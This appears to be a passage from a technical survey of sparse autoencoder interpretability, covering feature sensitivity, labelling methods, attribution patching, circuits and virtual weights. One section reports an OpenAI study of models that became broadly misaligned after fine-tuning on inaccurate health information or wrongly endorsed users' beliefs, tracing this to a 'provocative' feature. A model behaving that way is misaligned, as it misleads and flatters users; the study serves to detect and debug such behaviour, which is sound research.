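In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common this problem is. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages and asked for 10 new texts that shared whatever the passages had in common. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new texts that activate the feature. They did not use labels, because a poor label could make a good feature look insensitive. In early trials, adding labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate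 the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Of 10,000 features sampled from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 were common enough to test and stayed active when their example passages were shortened. Most had high sensitivity, meaning that they were active on a large share of new texts meant to activate them. But among the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Eight features with label scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. For three of those eight, the reason may be that the new texts began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature.

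Human judges checked whether the new texts were fair tests by comparing them with the original passages, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Most failures therefore seem to be due to the features rather than flaws in the texts.

Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a narrower feature is active instead. For example, a mathematics feature might be inactive on algebra because there is a separate algebra feature. The study left out rare features and many that depend on longer contexts, and it excluded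 a larger share of features from the larger dictionaries (79% at a million, 51% at 65,000). The averages therefore apply only to fairly common and simple features.

Poor sensitivity matters most when someone relies on a feature being inactive. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" is active on only some harmful requests, its inactivity is weak evidence that a request is safe.

### Labels based on the output

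A label based on activating text may be a poor guide to what the feature does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested neuron labels that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4, both as claims about when the neurons are active and as claims about their causal role. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tests two ways of labelling features by their effects. VocabProj gives a language model the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses according to its logit weights. TokenChange raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and gives the labelling model the tokens whose logits changed most. TokenChange includes indirect effects through later layers, but VocabProj takes less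 compute because it needs only one matrix multiplication.

One study tested labels in two ways. For the input test, a model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model under study generated text with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, which random guessing would get right one time in three.

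Labels from activating text did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points, but others were much smaller, such as the gap of about 6 or 7 points on the output test for Gemma 2's residual-stream features. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, and both facts are needed to see that it contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers compared the two kinds of label for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, only 41% of the pairs were similar, and 13% had no clear relation.

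Output tokens also helped activate features that had seemed dead. The team took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features with no known activating text and built prompts from their output tokens and labels. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token, so the features they activated may still have no role in ordinary text.

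Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the texts that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. One feature makes Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation, but its activating texts have no simple theme, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects on the output. Discarding every feature with a low score would therefore lose some that are useful for steering.

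Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also avoid collecting text that activates each feature. They insert a feature's decoder vector into a language model's activations and fine-tune the later layers to describe the feature in words. The fine-tuned model can label features it was not trained on, including some from other dictionaries. With an added adapter, it can also label features from other language models.

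### Labels from human tags

Labels can also come from text that people have categorised. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They counted a feature as predicting a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which the feature was active was above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the best one for each feature-tag pair.

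They measured the match with a version of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted posts that really have the tag, and recall is the share of tagged posts that the feature finds. These correspond to specificity and sensitivity. Write TP for correct predictions, FP for false alarms and FN for tagged posts that the feature missed:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

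In the ordinary score, w = 1. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted w for how common each tag is, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With their settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball":

| Feature responds to | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Ordinary F1 | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
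| Baseball | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Sport in general | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Home runs | 20 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The baseball feature scores higher on both measures, but the adjustment puts the narrow feature well ahead of the broad one. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that strict settings work because users often don't tag a post's minor topics. A strict score favours high thresholds, which limit the matches to posts that discuss a topic at length.

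They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that showed little sign of affecting the output, and kept the 50 best matches. The resulting labels also worked well for steering, even when the researchers skipped the check for output effects.

This procedure labels features by their measured match to human judgements instead of by a language model's guess, but it can find only concepts that people have tagged, and it leaves most features unlabelled. At the lowest threshold, a feature must still be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens, so a feature that responds to a single word in a long post will not qualify, even if it identifies that word perfectly.

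## Attributing an output to features

A dashboard describes a feature across a whole corpus. Attribution concerns one output on one prompt.

### The basic formula

Attribution explains a single number, m. This is usually the logit of one possible next token minus the logit of another, for example "sad" minus "happy". The model's activity x at the dictionary's layer affects m through all the later layers.

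Each entry of the gradient g is the rate at which m changes as the corresponding entry of x increases. Standard software computes g in a backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers. If x changes by a small vector Δ, then m changes by about g · Δ.

Zeroing feature i subtracts f_i d_i from x. If that change is small enough, m falls by about

a_i = f_i (d_i · g)

This is the feature's attribution, as Templeton and colleagues calculated it for Claude 3 Sonnet. It is large only when the feature is strongly active and the output is sensitive to the feature's direction. A positive value means that the feature pushes the output toward the first token, and a negative value toward the second.

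The features do not account for all of x. Since x = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i + e, multiplying everything by g gives

g · x = g · b_dec + Σ a_i + g · e

The error gets a share because the later layers take x itself as input, not the dictionary's reconstruction, so the part of x missing from the reconstruction still affects the output. The shares add up to g · x, which usually differs from m because the later layers are not linear.

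The calculation must hold the error e fixed. If a program instead recomputes e as x − x̂ whenever a feature changes, the error moves by the opposite amount and cancels the change, so every feature's gradient is zero (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits*).

### The worked example continued

In the earlier worked example, x = (2.7, 0.6), features 1 and 3 were active, and b_dec was zero. Suppose g = (0.5, −1).

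| Part of x | Vector | Calculation | Share of g · x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (2, 0) | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 0) | 0 × (−1) | 0 |
| Feature 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Error | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.05 + 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Total | (2.7, 0.6) | 1.35 − 0.6 | 0.75 |

The error vector is only 8% as long as x but supplies a third of the total because it points in a direction that strongly affects this output. A reconstruction can therefore look accurate and still leave out much of what determined an answer.

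Feature 2 has a share of zero because it is inactive. But the output is more sensitive to its direction (d_2 · g = −1) than to either of the others, so activating it could have a large effect.

### Ablation as the check

Ablating a feature at one position, with the error left unchanged, measures its full effect on m, including what the linear estimate misses. But it needs a separate forward pass (a run of the model) for each active feature at each position. A prompt of 20 tokens with 300 active features per token would need 6,000 forward passes, while attribution estimates all 6,000 effects with one forward and one backward pass.

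Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to make a shortlist of features and then ablated them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recommend the same two steps for other parts of a model, such as neurons and attention heads. Ablation measures effects exactly, so it removes false positives, which have a high estimate but little effect. It still misses any feature or component that has a large effect but a low estimate, because these false negatives never make the shortlist.

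Another option is to compare the prompt with a second one instead of with zero. Marks and colleagues, for example, paired "The teacher" with "The teachers" to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are". If f_i′ is the feature's activation on the second prompt, the estimated change in m from substituting it is

(f_i′ − f_i)(d_i · g)

This version is called attribution patching, and it approximates activation patching. Features that are equally active on both prompts receive zero attribution, which helps when the question is only about the difference between the prompts.

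### Tests on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature on two prompts and compared the effects with the attribution estimates. The correlation with ablation was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation, so a feature's activation strength is a poor predictor of its effect on the next token.

The first prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and m was the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Of the two features with the highest attribution, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. Apart from features active on the start-of-text marker, the most active features included one that responded just to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and another that responded just to the word "alone".

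The second prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", required several steps. Here m compared "Sacramento", the right answer, with "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers (Bryant's team). Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th.

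These features might be active whenever Bryant is mentioned, so the researchers also asked the model about his team's biggest rival. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, now followed by features for rivalry and competition. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This is good evidence that the method identifies the features that matter for each question.

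Two prompts are a small sample, and Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the top features represented only the input or the answer, not any intermediate steps. They suspect that most of the computation on those prompts happens before or after the middle layer, the only one their dictionaries cover.

### The choice of comparison token

Attribution explains the difference between two tokens' logits, so the list of features can change with the tokens compared. A feature that raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" equally has an attribution of zero when those two are compared, even if the model would not have named a city without it. The same feature may rank near the top when "Sacramento" is compared with a word such as "the".

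Templeton and colleagues found that some comparison tokens brought up features for trivia questions or for places in general. They suspect that these features lead the model to name a city rather than continue with something true but useless, such as repeating the question. Both lists of features are valid, but each explains the model's preference over a different comparison token. One can also compare a token's logit with the average logit of the whole vocabulary, which avoids choosing a single comparison token.

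### Accuracy on open models

Later tests cover more prompts and models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests the gradient estimate on eleven tasks and four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, with one dictionary per model. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the estimate predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases.

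They compared this with a prediction from correlation, which fits a line to the output and the feature's activation across many prompts. The line predicted the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, partly because it used only the last token of each prompt. Many features were never active there, so the line predicted no effect, which the researchers counted as a miss.

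A feature can also correlate with the output without affecting it. Suppose two features are always active together and only the second affects the output. Across prompts, the first feature predicts the output perfectly, but zeroing it doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues prove that no statistic computed only from activations and outputs can rule out such cases in general. The gradient can rule them out because it is computed from the model's own operations.

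The estimates also help in choosing features to steer with. In each of 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues steered with each candidate feature at its maximum activation to find the one that changed the output most. Attribution ranked that feature first in 16 comparisons, while one correlational score did so in three and another in one. At five times the maximum activation, however, the effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size, so attribution is a poor guide to very strong steering.

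Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found a correlation above 0.999 between the estimated and true effects of single features in GPT-2. They patched about 2,500 features at each of two layers, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. The correlation was much higher than the 0.81 for Claude 3 Sonnet, perhaps because swapping one name changes most features less than zeroing them does, or because GPT-2 is much smaller.

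The main part of a linear estimate's error grows with the square of the size of the change. When Zhang and Wang replaced GPT-2's whole residual stream at one position, the estimate's error was about 42%, compared with about 5% for single attention heads. One feature on one token is usually a small part of the stream, so a linear estimate should work relatively well for it.

### Where the linear estimate fails

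The gradient describes how the output responds to small changes around the current activity, so the estimate fails when the output responds differently to a large change. The simplest case is **saturation**. Suppose a feature raises m by 1 as its activation goes from 0 to 1, and has no further effect above 1. If its activation is 4, a small change doesn't affect m, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, even though ablating the feature would lower m by 1.

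Ablation has a related weakness. If either of two features can keep m at its ceiling on its own, removing just one has no effect, so neither appears to matter. Researchers would have to ablate both together to see their effect.

**Attention patterns** often saturate. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. When nearly all of it goes to one token, a small change in the activity hardly alters the shares, but removing an important feature could shift the attention to another token, an effect the linear estimate can miss. Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in Pythia-12B, among the vectors that attention heads use to match one position with another. They recompute the attention shares exactly and use the linear estimate only for what follows, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They did not test this method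 on dictionary features, but Templeton and colleagues suggest using it to improve their own estimates.

**Cancellation** is a separate problem. Suppose a component raises m by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the linear estimate of the indirect part is 2% too large, the estimated total is 0.002, which is 50 times too small. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution, and average the absolute values of the results. A cancellation that depends on one layer then disappears from at least one of the estimates.

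Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in the attribution estimates to the response of the later layers rather than to the component they changed. Correcting for the curvature of that component's activation function made the estimates worse. It is therefore impossible to tell from a feature or its dictionary alone whether the feature's attribution will be accurate.

### Integrated gradients and cheaper corrections

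Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with an average along a path. To estimate the effect of zeroing a feature, the method lowers its activation in steps, takes the gradient at each step and averages the results:

a_i = f_i × (average of d_i · g along the path from 0 to f_i)

In the saturation example, ten equal steps put the activation at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3 and the attribution is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The true effect is 1, and smaller steps would give a closer estimate.

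In Pythia-70M, a small model, Marks and colleagues found that ordinary attribution was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients, which they calculated with ten steps, largely fixed this. Features that do not depend on one another can share the same backward passes, so the computation grows with the number of steps and the number of successive layers. Calculating a separate path for every component takes far more computation, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of a model with 8 billion parameters.

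One proposed correction adds a second-order term to the estimate, which takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. For the five most important attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the task with two people, this reduced the average error from 20% to 8% of the range of true effects, and splitting the correction into five steps reduced it to 3.5%. The single-step version can overshoot, and on the same task with Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%.

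A different approach is to measure a few components exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. Measuring those components exactly therefore removes most of the error and helps correct the remaining estimates.

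*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradients in ordinary attribution with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing up a network's output. This takes the same amount of computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared RelP, using one backward pass, with integrated gradients, using ten. RelP gave better results in almost every setting, but not for dictionary features in the residual stream.

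### Sparse feature circuits

Attribution can also identify a circuit, a set of features that together produce a behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They scored each feature and error term by its effect on the output, and kept those above a threshold. They also estimated how the features affected one another.

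Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". To test a circuit C, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the whole model, and m(∅) is the result with everything fixed at its average. If these are 4 and 0, a circuit that gives 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

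Circuits with fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half required about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few of these features and error terms destroyed the model's performance on the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. These figures exclude the first two layers, whose features mostly respond to specific words and so would not carry over to new sentences.

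The comparison favours features in two ways. First, each error term counts as one item but is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a neuron. When the researchers left out the error terms in the residual stream, performance dropped sharply. Second, Marks and colleagues counted single entries of vectors such as the MLP output as neurons. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B using the values inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear step, and needed about 100 times fewer neurons. With the relevance-based method, about 200 of these neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits. The original result therefore does not show that finding small circuits requires a dictionary.

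Features may still be easier to interpret than neurons (single vector entries). On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave an average interpretability score of 62 to the features most important for one agreement task, compared with 30 for the most important neurons. But a circuit small enough to study by hand may leave out most of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a circuit of 86 features and error terms, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark the clause between the subject and its verb, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

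### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used attribution to correct a biased classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the right answer as well as profession did, so the classifier could fit the training data by using either one.

They found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy and read each one's dashboard. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that responds to female-associated words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". They set these 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the gender column, 50% means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender.

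| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After retraining on the original biased data, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked much worse, even though the method had the advantage of using the balanced data. The researchers could not interpret the neurons, so they used that data to choose which ones to remove.

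This is one of the clearest practical results for dictionary features, because the edit needed no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. But the researchers had created the bias and knew what to look for, so the test does not show how reliably a person would notice an unexpected bias among the features of a much larger model.

### OpenAI's study of misaligned completions

An output can also be a whole answer. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, December 2025) uses attribution to find features behind bad behaviour. ("Latent" is another word for a feature.) OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activations had changed most. That method requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the behaviour.

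The newer method needs only the misaligned model. The researchers chose prompts that sometimes led to a bad answer and sometimes to a good one, and sampled one of each for every prompt. They estimated how much each feature's activation on the prompt raised the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. Averaging over tokens and answer pairs reduced the influence of details specific to one prompt.

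Their formula differs slightly from the basic one. It does not use the encoder, and measures a feature's presence by taking the dot product of its decoder vector with the activity and subtracting the average value of that product. This is simpler, but it counts overlapping features more than once. In the worked example, with an average of zero, the three features would score 1.35, −0.6 and −1.05, so feature 2 would receive a substantial score although it is inactive in the encoder's output.

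The researchers therefore checked the results by steering. They used 35 pairs of answers for a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs for one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution, out of a dictionary that typically has two million. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and amplified it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the resulting answers.

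In both cases and in both directions, more of these features changed the behaviour than did the 100 selected by activation difference, and the average change was larger. This supports using attribution to choose features for further testing. Amplifying a feature in a well-behaved model shows that it can produce the behaviour, but suppressing it in the misaligned model is better evidence that it contributed to the behaviour there.

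The same feature ranked first in both cases. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% in one test and undesirable agreement by 40% in the other, more than any other feature tested. It activates most strongly on long political arguments, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". When the researchers steered with it, the model wrote aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so they named the feature "provocative".

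## Connections between features read from the weights

Researchers have to recalculate attribution for every prompt because the activations and the gradient change. But part of the connection between two features is the same on every prompt, and they can calculate it from the dictionary's weights alone.

### The virtual weight

When feature i is active, it adds f_i d_i to the residual stream. A later feature j takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector w_j. Feature i therefore contributes

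f_i (d_i · w_j)

to the later feature. The activation f_i depends on the prompt, but d_i · w_j does not. This inner product is the virtual weight, V_ij. It behaves like the weight of a connection between the two features, although the model has no such connection among its parameters. The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues' account of the residual stream.

Suppose a later feature in the worked example has the encoder vector (1, 1) and reads x before any other component adds to it.

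| Part of x | Virtual weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Error | – | – | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Total | | | 3.3 |

The total is exactly (1, 1) · (2.7, 0.6) = 3.3, because the dot product distributes over addition. The later feature then adds its bias and applies ReLU, so a bias of −1 would give it an activation of 2.3. Feature 3 has the largest virtual weight, but feature 1 contributes more because it is twice as active.

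In a real model there are usually other layers between the two features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the earlier feature can then act on the later one directly through the stream, through attention heads that carry its output onward, or by way of other features. The virtual weight covers only the direct route. For a cross-layer transcoder, whose features have several decoder vectors each, the virtual weight uses the sum of those that act before the later feature reads the stream:

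V_ij = (Σ d_i^ℓ) · w_j

where ℓ runs from the layer of feature i to the layer just before that of feature j.

### Crossing an MLP

Virtual weights between SAE features leave out the computation in the MLPs between them. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs ReLU(A + B − 1), where A and B are the activations of two SAE features, and a later feature takes that output as input. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if B is 1, but has no effect if B is 0. The link from A to the later feature is therefore 0 on some prompts and 1 on others, so no single number describes it. SAE features typically involve many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

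A researcher can measure the connection between two features on one prompt, but the result may not hold on other prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. That measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

A transcoder avoids this problem because its features replace the MLP. Each feature contributes f_i (d_i · w_j) to a later feature, the product of an input-dependent activation f_i and a fixed weight d_i · w_j. The nonlinearity is inside the feature's activation. In the example above, a transcoder could learn a feature with the activation ReLU(A + B − 1), whose connection to the later feature would be constant. The result is only as accurate as the transcoder's approximation of the MLP.

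Dunefsky and colleagues compute the same product with token vectors in place of decoder vectors. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary and call the result a de-embedding. It shows how much each token would directly contribute to the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and other European surnames.

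### How well transcoders performed

Transcoders would be of little use if their features were harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

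On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also disturbed the models' predictions no more than SAEs did at the same sparsity, and often less. However, the team chose the learning rate to suit transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have performed as well.

They then tried to work out what features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any of the text that activates them. For one feature, they traced contributions from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the examples that activate it most strongly did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The result is impressive, but it relied on activations from particular prompts as well as on the weights.

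A further test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 37. The relevant features in a late layer had strong weight-based connections, through one attention head, to early features for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are only 100 such numbers in a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder reproduced the behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made the transcoder's performance much worse, and even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

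Some transcoder features may differ little from the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many are "neurons in disguise". Others combine a few neurons. For example, the researchers could use the weights of four neurons to reconstruct the decoder vectors of two features that respond to "red". In such cases the transcoder may still help by combining neurons that each have several meanings into a clear concept.

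### Interference

Features that never occur together can have large virtual weights between them, but these weights have no effect on what the model does. This is another form of interference that results from having more features than dimensions.

In the worked example, suppose the later feature must have a weight of 1 from feature 1 and 1.4 from feature 3. Only the encoder vector (1, 1) gives those values, and it also gives a weight of 1 from feature 2, whether or not that connection is useful. An encoder vector with two entries can't set three weights independently. The unwanted weight does no harm if feature 2 is active only where other inputs keep the later feature off.

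Ameisen and colleagues saw this in an 18-layer research model. One feature makes the model name a game, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They then checked the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that sample. They call the result suggestive because a larger sample might have included a few rare cases where these features were active together.

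The overlap between two features matters less if they are rarely active at the same time. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a measure that combines the overlap with how the features are used, which distinguishes frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. In their experiments, SAEs with constrained architectures mainly reduced the overlap between features that are active together.

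### Expected residual attribution and TWERA

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often it is used. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average direct contribution of feature i to feature j, counting only tokens where j is active:

ERA_ij = E[1(f_j > 0) f_i] V_ij

Here E is the average over all tokens, and 1(f_j > 0) is 1 when feature j is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have mixed meanings, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

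TWERA_ij = (E[f_i f_j] / E[f_j]) V_ij

For example, suppose the later feature has an activation of 1 on ten of 1,000 tokens, an activation of 10 on five others, and 0 on the rest. Five earlier features might then score as follows.

| Earlier feature | V | Where it is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | Never with the later feature | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | At 2, on the ten weak tokens | 0.02 | 0.33 |
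| R | 1 | At 2, on the five strong tokens | 0.01 | 1.67 |
| S | 0.05 | At 20, on all fifteen | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| T | −5 | Only where it keeps the later feature off | 0 | 0 |

Both measures remove P, which is pure interference. TWERA ranks R above Q because R is active when the later feature matters most. For the game feature, sorting by TWERA kept related features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, and filtered out many unrelated ones.

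Feature S illustrates one of TWERA's faults. Its virtual weight is a twentieth of Q's, but S scores three times as high because it is so active. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values, so the measure does much more than remove interference. It largely ranks features by how often they occur together, and the ranking may change with the text used to calculate it.

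Neither measure handles inhibition well. Feature T has a strong and useful effect, stopping the later feature from activating, but it gets the same score as P because the more completely one feature suppresses another, the less often the two are active together. A third limitation is that both measures cover only the direct route and ignore what attention carries between tokens.

To compare such measures, researchers need to know which weights are real. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained tiny networks to imitate a known computation, for instance with 128 features represented in 16 dimensions. They counted a weight as real if removing it made the network noticeably worse. Large weights were not always real, and the measures they tried were more promising for keeping the most important weights than for finding every real one. They describe these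 results as very preliminary.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests a different approach on the same kind of toy network, using training to determine how important each weight is. When the researchers kept only the highest-ranked weights, this method gave the best results of any they compared. At some settings, the reduced network did better than the original because they had removed harmful weights.

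### Using only the strongest weights

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) label transcoder features from the weights, without averaging over a dataset or using a language model to write the labels. Their method, WeightLens, keeps only connections that are extreme compared with the feature's other connections, assuming that the rest are probably noise.

For each feature, the program first lists the tokens with unusually high de-embedding scores. It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights and adds the tokens from their labels to the list. Finally, it runs each token through the model and drops those that do not activate the feature, because even an extreme weight can be interference.

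For features that respond to particular tokens, the labels were as good as or better than those from standard methods. The method cannot label features that depend on context, because no single token reliably activates them. The researchers use activations and attention on real text for those features instead.

### Addition

Another way to reduce interference is to study only features active on one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. They kept features that were active on at least 10 of these sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and in their own 18-layer model. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, or at most about four million pairs.

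Most of the remaining connections made sense. Some features detect one of the numbers being added, such as a number ending in 6. These connect to "lookup table" features, which are active for a particular combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. Separate features track the sum's approximate size. Almost no feature represents the whole answer until the last layers.

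The lookup step is necessary because of how features add up their inputs. Before ReLU, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has the value p(a) + q(b), with the bias included in one of the terms. It follows that

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect a sum of 5 in one step. Lookup features provide the intermediate step.

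The addition study is the best evidence so far that people can read a general computation from virtual weights, but addition is an unusually easy case. There were only 10,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could plot each feature's activation on every one. They had mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text examples, for instance mistaking the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. Outside arithmetic, they had some success with features for harmful requests, which receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. They found most other connections hard to understand, partly because of interference and partly because virtual weights leave out attention.

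### Measuring interference in a whole model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) calculated all the virtual weights of a one-layer model. The model's 2.9 million parameters yield about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits.

The largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" promotes the output token "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever the weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. A badly trained dictionary cannot be the cause, because the weight connects an input token directly to an output token.

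The researchers measured two things about each weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) when they remove the weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight V from a source with activation s to a token with probability p, this is

½ V² E[s² p(1 − p)]

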